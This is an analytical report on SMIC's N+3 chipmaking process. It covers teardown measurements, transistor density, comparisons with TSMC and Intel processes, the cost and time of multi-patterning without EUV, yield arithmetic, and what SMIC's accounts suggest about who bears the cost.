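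N+2 was discovered about fourteen months after N+1, and N+3 appeared more than two years after that. N+3 seems to be the finest process SMIC has in production as of October 2026. Huawei's latest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale that month in the Mate 90 Pro Max. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the hardware-review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open and found two dies bonded together, one made on N+3 and the other on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this, and The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* reports that Huawei does not disclose who makes the chip. If Geekerwan is right, the new chip's gains come from stacking and design, because its finer die uses the same process as the previous year's chip.

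### What a teardown measures, and what it misses

The fullest public measurements of N+3 come from Ahmad and Wagner, who compared the Kirin 9030 with MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. They first photographed the bare die. Processor cores, graphics units and memory each have a recognisable texture in these photographs, so an analyst can outline each block and calculate its area. For the earlier Kirin 9020, they used a photograph by Kurnal, another chip analyst.

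They then cut thin slices and imaged them with an electron microscope. One slice runs across the fins and shows them end-on, along with every second wiring layer. Another, at right angles to the first, shows the gates and the remaining wiring layers. The analyst can read distances directly from these slices, but most of the images cover a strip less than 600 nanometres wide, on a die more than ten millimetres across.

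A slice can also land in the wrong place. One cut through the graphics area showed three fins of one transistor type in each row and five of the other, which looked like an unusual kind of logic. X-ray analysis of the elements in the slice then revealed that the cut had hit a block of memory beside the graphics circuits.

The N6 measurements indicate the size of the error. Ahmad and Wagner measured a fin pitch of 34 nanometres, while published figures for its parent process, N7, are usually 33. One wiring layer measured 43 nanometres instead of the expected 40, probably because MediaTek had left some positions empty. Ahmad and Wagner advise readers to treat single-digit-nanometre features as approximate and to rely more on the difference between the two chips.

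The images also don't show which light source the scanner used. Ahmad and Wagner can tell double from quadruple patterning by the pattern of line widths, but they do not assign any layer to EUV or DUV. A fab without EUV would be expected to use quadruple patterning, but the main reason to believe SMIC has no EUV scanners is that ASML is not allowed to sell it any.

Yield also can't be measured from chips on sale, because they have all passed testing and the failures stay at the factory. After the Mate 60 Pro appeared, some commentators put N+2's yield at 10%. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, argued that it was much higher. They cited contacts in China, transistors that looked clean and uniform in TechInsights' images, and Chinese users' reports that speed varied little from phone to phone, but they acknowledged that none of it was conclusive. Clean images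 show that SMIC controls its etching well at the spots pictured, but many dies could still fail because of scattered defects, which a handful of slices would almost never catch.

Examining a finished chip also reveals only part of what it cost to make. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of masks, from which an engineer can estimate how many exposures a wafer needs. But the chip doesn't show how slowly the scanners ran or how often the fab stripped a misaligned layer and printed it again.

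### N+2, N+3 and N6 side by side

Designers build logic from standard cells, which sit side by side in rows of equal height. A cell's area depends largely on two dimensions, the gate pitch and the cell height. The gate pitch is the distance from one gate (the electrode that switches a transistor on and off) to the next, and it sets the cell's width. The cell height is the height of the row. Engineers number the wiring layers above the transistors M0, M1, M2 and so on, starting from the bottom.

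| Measure | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6, high-density cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Fin pitch | – | 30 to 32 nm | 34 nm |
| M0 pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | about 42 nm | 38 nm | about 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | about 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | about 40 nm |
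| Transistor density (MTr/mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The dimensions come from Ahmad and Wagner. They describe N+2 mostly by how much N+3 shrank from it, so several figures in the N+2 column are calculated back from N+3. They compare fin pitch only for N+3 and N6.

Density in the last row means millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Nobody counted the transistors. The figure comes from a formula known as the Bohr metric, after the Intel engineer Mark Bohr, which estimates the density of a typical mix of logic from two common cells. The first is a NAND gate with two inputs, which has four transistors and is three gate pitches wide. The second is a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and has 32 transistors in a width of 19 gate pitches. The NAND gate gets a weight of 60% and the flip-flop 40%:

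density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

The first bracketed term is 0.8 + 0.674 = 1.474. For N+3, the gate pitch times the cell height is 57 × 228 = 12,996 square nanometres, or 0.012996 square micrometres. Dividing 1.474 by that area gives 113.4 transistors per square micrometre, or 113.4 million per square millimetre. The same calculation gives 107.7 million for N6 (57 × 240 nanometres) and 92.8 million for N+2 (63 × 252 nanometres).

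N+3 is therefore about 22% denser than N+2 and 5% denser than N6. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3's lead comes entirely from cells that are 12 nanometres shorter. That lead would disappear if N+3's true gate pitch were 60 nanometres instead of 57, so N+3 and N6 are best regarded as roughly equal in density.

The formula also covers only logic, although SRAM fills much of a modern processor. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the densest SRAM cell in N+3 covers 0.026 square micrometres, slightly less than the equivalent cell in TSMC's N7 and N6. SRAM shrank by about 19% from N+2 to N+3, partly because N+2's cells were unusually large for a 7nm-class process. The largest shared cache on the Kirin 9030 reaches only 66% of the density its cell size would allow, because supporting circuits take up the remaining area.

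Huawei uses a different measure, which produces larger numbers. According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, gave an "equivalent" density of about 155 MTr/mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro and about 238 for the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro. The Bohr metric gives 113.4 for the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei's figure for the newer chip cannot be compared with TSMC's or Intel's Bohr densities, and a headline that compares them will greatly overstate SMIC's progress.

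### How SMIC made its cells smaller

Both the gate pitch and the cell height fell by about 9.5% between N+2 and N+3, so each cell takes up 18% less area. Finer patterning alone does not achieve this, because a cell also needs room for contacts and for insulation between transistors. SMIC reduced that space through design-technology co-optimisation (DTCO), in which engineers change the cell layout and the manufacturing process together. Ahmad and Wagner identified three DTCO steps, each with a drawback.

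The first was to reduce the number of fins. Current flows through a transistor's fins, so a transistor with more fins can charge the wires connected to it faster. The earliest fin processes used three or four per transistor. N+3 uses two, which makes room for a shorter cell but weakens the transistor. SMIC seems to have recovered part of the loss by making its fins taller and narrower. They are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. A taller fin carries more current, but it is more fragile and harder to etch evenly across a wafer.

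TSMC also uses two fins in N6's high-density cells, but it offers designers three-fin cells for circuits that have to be fast. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030, even in its fastest core. They suggest that SMIC's smaller customer base and China's limited chip-design software explain the narrower choice of cells.

The second step was to put the gate contact, which connects the gate to the wiring above, directly over the transistor. In the older arrangement, which N6 still uses, the contact sits to one side, over the insulation between the cell's two kinds of transistor. N+3's cells don't have to reserve that space, but the gate contact sits very close to the source and drain contacts, so a small placement error can cause a short circuit.

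The third concerns the insulation between neighbouring cells in a row. Manufacturers used to separate them with a double diffusion break, which takes up two gate pitches. Both N+3 and N6 use a single break. The formula already assumes a single break, because it counts a two-input NAND gate as three pitches wide, two for the gates and one for the break. With a double break, the NAND gate would be four pitches wide and the flip-flop 20. The value in the first brackets would fall from 1.474 to 1.24, and N+3's density from 113 to 95. However, a single break makes a transistor's behaviour depend more on what sits next to it. SMIC has to measure these effects and build them into the models that chip designers use, or the finished circuits will not run as the designers expect.

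SMIC also chose to use three M1 wires for every two gates in N+2 and N+3, while TSMC's N6 has one wire per gate. The extra wires make it easier to connect the transistors in a crowded cell, but they reduce the M1 pitch to 38 nanometres, which requires double patterning. TSMC has used the three-to-two ratio in some processes, including its 5nm family, and later returned to one wire per gate.

### Why a tighter pitch than Intel's is not a better process

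N+3 attracted attention because its M0 pitch of 32.5 nanometres is about 10% tighter than the 36 nanometres in Panther Lake, a processor Intel makes on 18A, its most advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner put this comparison in their title but call it cherry-picked, though true.

M0 wires are short and connect the terminals of transistors within a cell. Their pitch is not in the density formula and affects density only by limiting how short a cell can be. M0 pitch is 19% tighter on N+3 than on N6, but the cells are only 5% shorter, because SMIC used much of the finer pitch to fit a fifth M0 signal wire between the power lines of each cell. N+2 and N6 have four, but self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) usually requires an odd number. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that going back to four would cut the cell height by roughly 15%.

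Intel can use wider M0 wires because 18A delivers power to the transistors from the back of the wafer. On an ordinary chip, including N+3, wide power lines take up space on the front that signal wires could use. Moving the power lines to the back leaves the front layers free for signals, so the wires there can be farther apart. 18A also supports a pitch of 32 nanometres, which Panther Lake does not use. Measured the same way, N+3's transistor density is 38% lower than that of Intel's highest-density 18A cells.

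SMIC's tight pitch also reduces wire quality. The M0 trenches that hold the copper are visibly narrower at the bottom than at the top, more so than in the two layers above, and their lining material has collected at the base. A slight taper is normal because it helps the copper fill the trench. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the larger taper in M0 to its tight pitch and its deep, narrow trenches. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* reports that 18A uses gate-all-around transistors and concludes that it is denser and considerably more power-efficient than SMIC's node.

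### Speed and power: how much is the process, and how much the design?

Ahmad and Wagner collected test results from several reviewers and found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as an Android flagship phone from three years earlier. It uses much more power than current rivals for the same work. SMIC's process and Huawei's processor design both contribute to the gap, and to separate them it helps to split a core's speed into two parts:

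speed = work per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

Work per cycle depends mainly on the design. Clock speed depends more on the process, because transistors that switch quickly at a low voltage allow a higher clock speed without overheating the phone. The table compares the Kirin's fastest (prime) core with three others in tests of integer arithmetic. The last column is the second column divided by the first.

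| Core (Kirin 9030 prime core = 1) | Work per cycle | Overall speed | Implied clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 performance core (2020) | 1.35 | 1.57 | about 1.16 |
| Arm C1 Ultra | 1.45 | about 2 | about 1.4 |
| Apple M5 performance core | 1.6 | 2.7 | about 1.7 |

The M1 is the fairest comparison because its core draws about the same power as Huawei's, around 4.5 watts. TSMC made it on a 5nm process, and it is still 57% faster. Most of that lead comes from work per cycle, so Apple's 2020 design was better than Huawei's 2025 design. Clock speed accounts for slightly more of the M5's lead than work per cycle does. TSMC's newer processes let Apple run a more complex core at a much higher clock speed than Huawei can run a simpler one on SMIC's.

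Design and process gains can't be separated perfectly, because a denser process lets designers fit more transistors in the same area and use them for wider cores and larger caches that do more work in each cycle. Some of what looks like better design therefore comes from a better process. Measured by work per cycle alone, Huawei's prime core matches Arm's Cortex-X2, a design from 2021, and Ahmad and Wagner regard this as a genuine achievement on SMIC's process.

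The gap in efficiency is larger. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's prime core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it about 5.4 times as efficient. This somewhat overstates the difference between the companies, because it compares a core that Apple built for efficiency with one that Huawei runs near its limit. Power rises faster than clock speed when a higher clock also needs a higher voltage, so Huawei's core would use much less energy per calculation at a lower speed.

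Comparing the same core on two processes is a cleaner test of the process, and the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on its N+2 process, allowed one in 2023. Besides Huawei's own cores, it contained the Cortex-A510, a small core that Arm licenses to many companies. Qualcomm had used the same core in its Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, which Samsung made on its 4nm-class 4LPX process. Patel and colleagues found that the two versions were practically equal in speed and power, so N+2 matched a supposedly more advanced process, at least for this core. They attributed the result partly to Samsung's poor yield, and a small, slow core is a poor test of how a process behaves at high clock speeds. No other manufacturer makes Huawei's cores on a current process, so the main cores of the Kirin 9030 can't be tested this way.

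Comparing the Kirin 9030 with the 9020, its predecessor on N+2, makes N+3's own contribution easier to see. The middle-sized cores have almost the same architecture in both chips but shrank by about 22%. The change in cell size would account for 18%, and better layout probably explains the rest. These cores also do 17% more integer work per cycle, which Ahmad and Wagner credit to design changes. But their power use rose even faster, so they became 7% less efficient at integer work, although their floating-point efficiency improved by 16%. The smallest cores became more efficient at both, with a 45% gain in integer work. Neither the middle cores nor the small ones could hold their rated top speed, which suggests that heat, power or stability limited them.

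Huawei used most of the saved area to add more circuits. The whole die is almost the same size as before, but it has an extra middle core, larger caches and six graphics units instead of four. Each graphics unit shrank by about 28% even though Huawei added hardware for ray tracing, a method of simulating light. With 50% more units running at an 11% higher clock, the graphics processor should be about 67% faster, and in two standard tests it was 70% and 79% faster. It is slightly ahead of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, but the leading phone chips of 2025 are about 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast in the same tests.

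The stacked Kirin 9050 Pro seems to have narrowed the gap with Apple's phone chips. According to IT之家, the investment research firm Bernstein estimates that it trails them by about three years, compared with about four for the previous generation.

### Is N+3 a 5nm process?

TechInsights concluded in December 2025 that SMIC's N+3 process "remains substantially less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner of the rival firm SemiAnalysis concluded that it matches TSMC's N6. The two findings are compatible because TechInsights compared N+3 with the generation above it, while SemiAnalysis compared it with a process in its own class.

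On the Bohr metric of transistor density, Ahmad and Wagner put TSMC's N5 at roughly 138 MTr/mm², which leaves N+3 about 18% below it. N+3 is about a fifth of the way from N6, at 107.7 MTr/mm², to N5. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* read TechInsights' findings similarly and placed N+3 among improved 7nm processes, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* describes it as between 7nm and 5nm.

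A week after the teardown, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) softened the firm's verdict, claiming that N+3's performance was "approaching 5nm-class technology". The phrase appears without figures in a summary of the whole phone, and the firm's later account of the process flow repeats the stricter verdict. TechInsights sells its detailed comparisons to subscribers, so others cannot check how far below 5nm it places N+3. SemiAnalysis has published dimensions for N+3, and they support the stricter verdict.

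In September 2023, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that SMIC could use the immersion scanners it was then allowed to buy to make a "5nm" process, which they already called N+3, with more than 130 MTr/mm². They expected a true 5nm chip from Huawei in 2025 or 2026 if the restrictions did not change, but the United States tightened its scanner rules a month later. A process called N+3 arrived in 2025, with a density about 13% below the forecast. Tighter controls may have caused the shortfall, or Patel and colleagues may have underestimated how hard it is to reach 5nm density without EUV.

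## What do the extra steps cost in money, time and working chips?

SMIC's N+3 packs logic about as densely as TSMC's N6, but SemiAnalysis judges it less mature and more expensive because it needs far more multi-patterning. Published cost models give a fair idea of how much money and time the extra steps take. SMIC does not publish its yields, so estimates of chips lost to defects rely on a standard formula and a few figures from unnamed sources.

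### What replaces one EUV exposure

A fab with an EUV scanner can pattern a fine wiring layer with one exposure and one etch. With an immersion scanner, it needs several masks, each with its own exposure, and often spacer depositions too. The table shows the number of main steps needed to get the finished pattern into the hard mask. It excludes coating, cleaning and measuring, which also increase.

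| Route to one fine wiring layer | Exposures (one mask each) | Spacer depositions | Etching and stripping steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EUV exposure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three immersion exposures (LELELE) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| SADP with two cut masks | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| SAQP with three block masks | 4 | 2 | 10 |

In the spacer schemes, most of the exposures cut lines instead of printing them.

By most estimates, one EUV exposure replaces three to five immersion exposures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* gives three for the critical metal layers at 7nm. AnandTech's *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time* gives four for TSMC wiring at a pitch of 46 nanometres. *EUV Ecosystem Expansion into DRAM Manufacturing* (Snyder, Light and Niroomand, 2021), a set of slides from the memory maker Micron and imec, gives four for some TSMC layers and five for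 TSMC's 5nm process.

TSMC made its first 7nm chips with three or four passes through an immersion scanner on a handful of layers, but much larger numbers also circulate. In 2014 Martin van den Brink, then ASML's president and chief technology officer, warned that some 7nm layers would need as many as 13 passes, according to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*. He also forecast 34 lithography steps for a 7nm chip with immersion scanners and nine with EUV, according to the forum thread *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* still presents the 34-to-nine comparison as fact, though it was a forecast from a company that sells EUV scanners.

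The number of extra exposures depends on how many layers need this treatment as well as on the exposures per layer. According to Snyder and colleagues, the industry used EUV on about three layers at "7nm+" and on more than ten at 5nm. If each EUV exposure replaced four immersion exposures, EUV saved about 9 exposures per wafer at 7nm+ and 30 or more at 5nm. Doing without it is therefore a moderate burden for a 7nm-class process and a heavy one for a 5nm-class process.

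### Where EUV becomes cheaper

Lithography specialist Chris Mack's rule of thumb is that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more (Stokel-Walker, *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, 2026).

A rough calculation shows why the break-even point falls near there. In 2014, eeNews Europe reported that an EUV scanner fit for 7nm production could cost $100 million to $120 million, twice the price of an immersion scanner. Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For EUV* reports that a later EUV model could expose 170 wafers an hour and was available about 85% of the time, which averages about 145 wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware gives 295 wafers an hour for ASML's NXT:2100i immersion scanner. Such machines run about 97% of the time, which averages about 286 wafers an hour.

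An EUV scanner that costs twice as much as an immersion scanner and exposes half as many wafers costs about four times as much per exposure. Each immersion exposure also needs its own coating, etching and measuring, which brings the break-even point down towards three immersion exposures per EUV exposure. The inputs come from different years, so this calculation is only a plausibility check.

Published estimates mostly fit the rule. A specialist named Renwick told SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, that three immersion exposures or SADP with two cuts cost roughly the same as one EUV exposure. He said this matched chipmakers' public estimates, so the choice depended more on quality, such as immersion's smoother line edges.

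On SemiWiki, Fred Chen, who also writes as chentfred, used cost estimates from Snyder and colleagues to argue that two immersion exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and that four are cheaper than EUV double patterning. Both results fit Mack's rule, under which two EUV exposures should cost about as much as six immersion exposures. Chen also says that two immersion passes use about half the energy of one EUV exposure, and that four use a little less than 85%. In *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, chentfred prefers two extra immersion masks to one EUV mask because of cost, throughput and availability.

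The break-even point has moved over time. In about 2017, Siemens published estimates by Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, in which one EUV exposure cost more than any immersion scheme. EUV scanners were then slow and had weak light sources. By July 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was saying that memory makers were replacing multi-patterning with cheaper single EUV exposures, according to the Ukrainian news report *Конкурент ASML* (bin.ua). ASML sells both kinds of machine but has a strong interest in selling more EUV scanners.

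At four exposures or more, the models favour EUV clearly. In 2017 imec considered a wiring layer with a pitch of 32 nanometres and called SAQP with three immersion block masks "cost-prohibitive". imec (2018) then compared three ways of making such layers:

| Patterning of the critical layers | Wafer cost | Process steps |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion only | 100 | 100 |
| Immersion lines, EUV blocks and vias | 80 | about 40 |
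| EUV for lines, blocks and vias | about 77 | about 20 |

The figures are relative to the immersion-only wafer. The step counts must refer only to the patterning in question, since EUV could not remove 80% of all the steps in making a chip. Most of the saving comes from using EUV for the blocks and vias (the vertical connections between wiring layers), which need many separate immersion masks, and very little comes from using it to print the lines.

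By imec's figures, a wafer made only with immersion scanners costs about 25% more than one with EUV blocks and vias. SMIC's N+3 process is close to this case, because its lowest wiring layer has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. But its next three layers have pitches of 38 to 44 nanometres and need fewer steps, so its extra cost is probably smaller. imec works closely with ASML and develops its processes with the company's scanners.

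Below a pitch of 24 nanometres, EUV needs several steps too. *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018) finds that, ignoring yield losses, patterning a wafer costs a similar amount with immersion or EUV. It still favours EUV, because the EUV routes lose fewer dies and take less time.

### Scanner hours and months in the fab

Comparisons of cost per exposure assume that the fab can buy as many scanners as it needs. A Chinese fab that needs a licence for each new machine is also limited by scanner time. At the average rates above, an EUV exposure takes about 25 seconds of scanner time and an immersion exposure about 13, so four immersion exposures take about twice as long as the EUV exposure they replace. They also use immersion scanners that already have to print the chip's other layers.

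Suppose, for illustration, that a 5nm-class process needs 60 immersion exposures and 10 EUV exposures per wafer. A fab without EUV replaces each EUV exposure with four immersion exposures, for a total of 100. An immersion scanner that averages 286 exposures an hour makes about 206,000 in a 30-day month, enough for 3,430 wafers at 60 exposures each but only 2,060 at 100, a 40% drop in output. For a 7nm-class process with three EUV layers, immersion exposures would rise only from 60 to 72 per wafer, and output would fall by 17%.

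Real scanners fall short of these totals. The 295-wafer rate is for one of ASML's newest immersion machines, which Chinese fabs cannot buy without a licence. Fabs also lose time when they slow a scanner to improve overlay, or when they strip and reprint a misaligned layer.

Extra steps also keep each wafer in the fab longer. SEMI describes a large fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and takes an average of four months to finish each one, so it holds about 400,000 unfinished wafers at any time. If the process took five months, the fab would hold 500,000. It would still finish 100,000 a month if its machines could keep up, but it would have more money tied up in unfinished wafers and would deliver each order a month later.

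If the 70 exposures in the example take four months, each takes about 1.7 days, including the etching, deposition and waiting around it. At that rate, the 30 extra exposures of the 5nm-class process would add about 50 days, and the 9 extra exposures of the 7nm-class process about 15. This roughly agrees with imec's estimate that EUV saves days or weeks per lot (the batch of wafers that moves through the fab together).

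The delay does the most harm while a process is new. Engineers improve yield by changing a step, running wafers through the line and examining the result, and they need many lots to develop a process. They learn more slowly when each lot takes longer, which is why imec considers the time needed to reach good yield as important as the cost of the wafer. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* estimates that a leading multi-patterning process needs up to twice as many exposures in total, takes longer to develop and has smaller margins of error.

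### From defects to working chips

The simplest model of yield treats defects as specks that land on the wafer at random. The average number of fatal defects on a die is the die's area multiplied by the defect density, which is the number of such defects per square centimetre. The share of dies with no defect at all is then:

Y = exp(−area × defect density)

Because area is in the exponent, a large die has a much lower yield than a small one made with the same process. At an illustrative defect density of 0.153 per square centimetre, an AI processor die of 600 square millimetres (6 square centimetres) has a yield of exp(−0.92), or 40%. A phone processor of 140 square millimetres has a yield of exp(−0.21), or 81%.

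A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer, where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of a die:

dies per wafer = π × d² ÷ (4 × A) − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives about 90 large dies, of which 36 work, and about 448 small ones, of which 362 work.

A yield of 80% on the large die would require a defect density of 0.037. A fab therefore has to remove about three-quarters of its defects to raise its yield from 40% to 80%, which doubles the number of working chips.

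Each mask used in multi-patterning adds defects. SemiWiki describes an imec yield model that assumes 0.005 defects per square centimetre for each immersion exposure, so one exposure multiplies the yield of a 600-square-millimetre die by about 0.97. In the example above, a 7nm-class process replaced its EUV exposures with 12 immersion exposures, which would multiply the large die's yield by 0.70. The 5nm-class process used 40, which would multiply it by 0.30. For the phone die, the factors are 0.92 and 0.76.

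EUV exposures also cause defects, so these factors overstate the difference between the two routes. EUV light delivers relatively few photons to each spot, and random variation in their number can break a line or join two together. In the data that SemiWiki cites, such defects increase sharply just below a pitch of 40 nanometres, so Chen argues that fabs need double patterning at the finest pitches even with EUV.

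Real defects tend to cluster, ruining some dies several times over and sparing others, so large dies usually yield better than the formula predicts. Misalignment can also cause losses that have little to do with specks. Greg Yeric, an Arm engineer, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow* that a multi-patterned layer may contain three or four misalignments, which can change the capacitance of the wires. A chip may then run too slowly to sell even if every connection is intact.

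Lower density also reduces the number of working chips per wafer. This matters commercially because chipmakers sell dies, not wafers, as a source quoted by Stokel-Walker points out. Logic that fills 600 square millimetres at the density of TSMC's N5 would need about 730 at the density of N+3. About 72 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and at the same defect density 33% of them work, which leaves 24 good dies instead of 36. This is an upper estimate of the loss, because memory and input-output circuits shrink less than logic between processes.

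### What a low yield does to the price of a chip

Snyder and colleagues report that TSMC charged $17,000 for a 5nm wafer. Suppose a fab without EUV has to charge 25% more, in line with imec's estimate, which brings the price to $21,250. Suppose it also has four times as many defects per square centimetre.

| Illustrative case | Working dies per wafer | Wafer price per working die |
|---|---|---|
| 600 mm² AI die, with EUV, 80% yield | 72 | $236 |
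| 600 mm² AI die, without EUV, 40% yield | 36 | $590 |
| 140 mm² phone die, with EUV, 95% yield | 425 | $40 |
| 140 mm² phone die, without EUV, 81% yield | 362 | $59 |

The AI die becomes two and a half times as expensive, mostly because of yield. But the extra $354 is small next to the price of a complete AI processor, which sells for thousands of dollars, as is the extra $19 on a phone chip next to the price of a flagship phone. A buyer who cannot get the foreign product can afford either increase. The loss of 36 working AI dies per wafer is harder to make up, because replacing them takes a second wafer and a second share of scanner time. In the 5nm-class example, where wafer output also falls by 40%, a halved yield would leave the fab with 30% as many working AI dies as it could otherwise have made with the same immersion scanners.

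### Selling dies with faults

A fab can recover some of the loss by selling imperfect dies. An AI processor contains many copies of the same computing core, so the maker can test each one, switch off those that fail and sell the chip with fewer cores. Designers can also include more cores than the specification requires, so that a die with a fault or two still meets it.

If 32 cores of 12 square millimetres each fill 384 square millimetres of the same 600-square-millimetre die, the other 216 square millimetres hold circuits that have to work. At the same defect density, those circuits have an exp(−0.33), or 72%, chance of having no defect. Each core has a 1.8% chance of a defect, so all 32 cores work on 56% of dies, exactly one fails on 33%, and exactly two fail on 9%.

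If the maker sells only perfect dies, the yield is 0.72 × 0.56, or 40%, as before. If it sells any die with at least 30 working cores, the yield is 0.72 × 0.98, or about 70%. The wafer then gives 63 saleable dies instead of 36, each with slightly less computing power than the full design. Phone processors gain less from this method because they have fewer identical parts.

Both figures describe the same wafers, so a reported yield means little unless the source specifies whether it counts only perfect dies or every die the maker can sell.

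### What Intel and TSMC chose when they could buy any machine

Intel and TSMC faced the same choice without export controls. By 2013, chipmakers had turned to immersion multi-patterning for 14nm because EUV could not yet meet their needs for resolution and productivity (Mallik, Vansumere and colleagues, 2013, *The need for EUV lithography at advanced technology for sustainable wafer cost*). In 2014 Intel's Mark Bohr told reporters that he would like to have EUV but could not bet his career on it, and that 7nm was "doable in my opinion without EUV".

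Intel's 10nm process, which was about as dense as other companies' 7nm, reached volume production only in 2019, about three years late. It used SAQP for its finest wires. According to Light Reading's *Huawei's 5G phones and the cost to China's biggest chipmaker* (2024), observers believe Intel eventually gave up on this approach and bought EUV machines. Multi-patterning was probably not the only cause of the delay, because Intel changed the metal in its finest wires to cobalt at the same time.

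TSMC started selling 7nm chips made without EUV in 2018 and supplied them in large numbers. That is hard to reconcile with the account of Richard Windsor, an analyst at Radio Free Mobile, who told Light Reading that TSMC, like Intel, had yields too low to be economic. TSMC did add EUV to an improved 7nm process in 2019, though, and used it much more widely at 5nm. According to Snyder and colleagues, TSMC has said that EUV helped it reduce defects faster.

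Pitch helps to explain the difference between the two companies. TSMC's finest 7nm wires have a pitch of about 40 nanometres, which double patterning can reach, whereas Intel used a finer pitch that needed quadruple patterning. SMIC's N+2 has about the same wire pitch as TSMC's process, so TSMC's success suggests that N+2 could reach a respectable yield. The lowest wiring layer in N+3 has a much finer pitch and probably uses quadruple patterning, which would make N+3 closer to Intel's troubled process. SMIC has the advantage of starting years later, though, when Intel's mistakes were known and better etching and deposition machines were on the market.

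### What people have reported about SMIC's yields

Public claims about SMIC's yields contain few numbers, and none comes from SMIC.

| Date | Who made the claim | Chip or process | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | commentators | Kirin 9000S, N+2 | 10% |
| 2023 | Patel, Ahmad and Xie | N+2 | much higher than 10% |
| May 2024 | Richard Windsor | SMIC's 7nm-class chips | too low to be economic |
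| July 2026 | the chief executive of Zeiss | Chinese multi-patterning in general | low, and not viable in the long run |
| December 2026 | unnamed "industry insiders" | advanced chips made with older lithography | about 40%, against a usual 80% |

The Zeiss claim comes from *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026). Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's scanners, so its chief executive has a commercial reason to call EUV indispensable. Windsor inferred his view from SMIC's accounts and his beliefs about Intel and TSMC.

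The 40% figure appears in a Hindustan Times article on proposed American restrictions. The article mentions that SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor on these machines, but it does not tie the yield to that chip or any other. It also does not specify the die size, the process or whether the insiders count dies with some cores switched off. The "usual 80%" is also hard to interpret without a die size, because a mature process may yield well over 90% on a small die and far less on a very large one.

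The yield formula helps narrow down what size of chip the insiders' 40% figure could describe. If it were the yield of a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9000S, which TechInsights measured at 107 square millimetres, the process would have 0.86 defects per square centimetre. A 600-square-millimetre die on the same process would then yield 0.6%, or about one perfect die for every two wafers. SMIC could hardly supply Huawei with large AI processors at that rate, even with faulty cores switched off. The 40% figure is more plausible for a large die, in which case SMIC's phone chips probably yield around 80% or more.

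None of these sources gives a price for SMIC's wafers, so the 25% premium in the example above is an assumption based on imec's model. SMIC's real premium could be higher or lower.

### What SMIC's accounts reveal, and who pays

SMIC's results for the first quarter of 2024 give a hint of the cost. Light Reading reports that sales rose 20% from a year earlier, to about $1.75 billion, while profit fell 73%, to $63.5 million. The cost of sales rose 31%, to more than $1.5 billion, so the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the chips, fell from about 21% to less than 14%. Costs grew by roughly $360 million, while sales grew by only about $290 million.

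SMIC's executives blamed the rise in costs on depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads a machine's price over its working life, because new equipment had just started running. Windsor suspected that SMIC was earning more of its revenue from multi-patterned chips with poor yields. Earl Lum of EJL Wireless Research, who used to work in the chip industry, agreed that the rise might indicate a yield problem.

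The accounts cannot settle the question, because SMIC was expanding its production of older chips at the same time, and new factories lower the margin until they fill up, whatever they make. The two explanations also overlap, since a fab that needs more exposures per wafer has to buy more scanners, etchers and deposition machines, and their cost appears as depreciation. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so the customer pays for defective dies and low yield does not directly reduce the foundry's margin. SMIC may have a different arrangement with Huawei, but neither company has published one. The quarter also came well before N+3 reached the market.

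If SMIC charges by the wafer, Huawei bears most of the yield loss and can pass part of the cost on to phone buyers. Light Reading expected that growing shipments of the phones would either reduce SMIC's profits further or raise prices, making foreign rivals better value by comparison. Chinese buyers of AI processors have fewer alternatives because American rules restrict sales of the best foreign ones to China.

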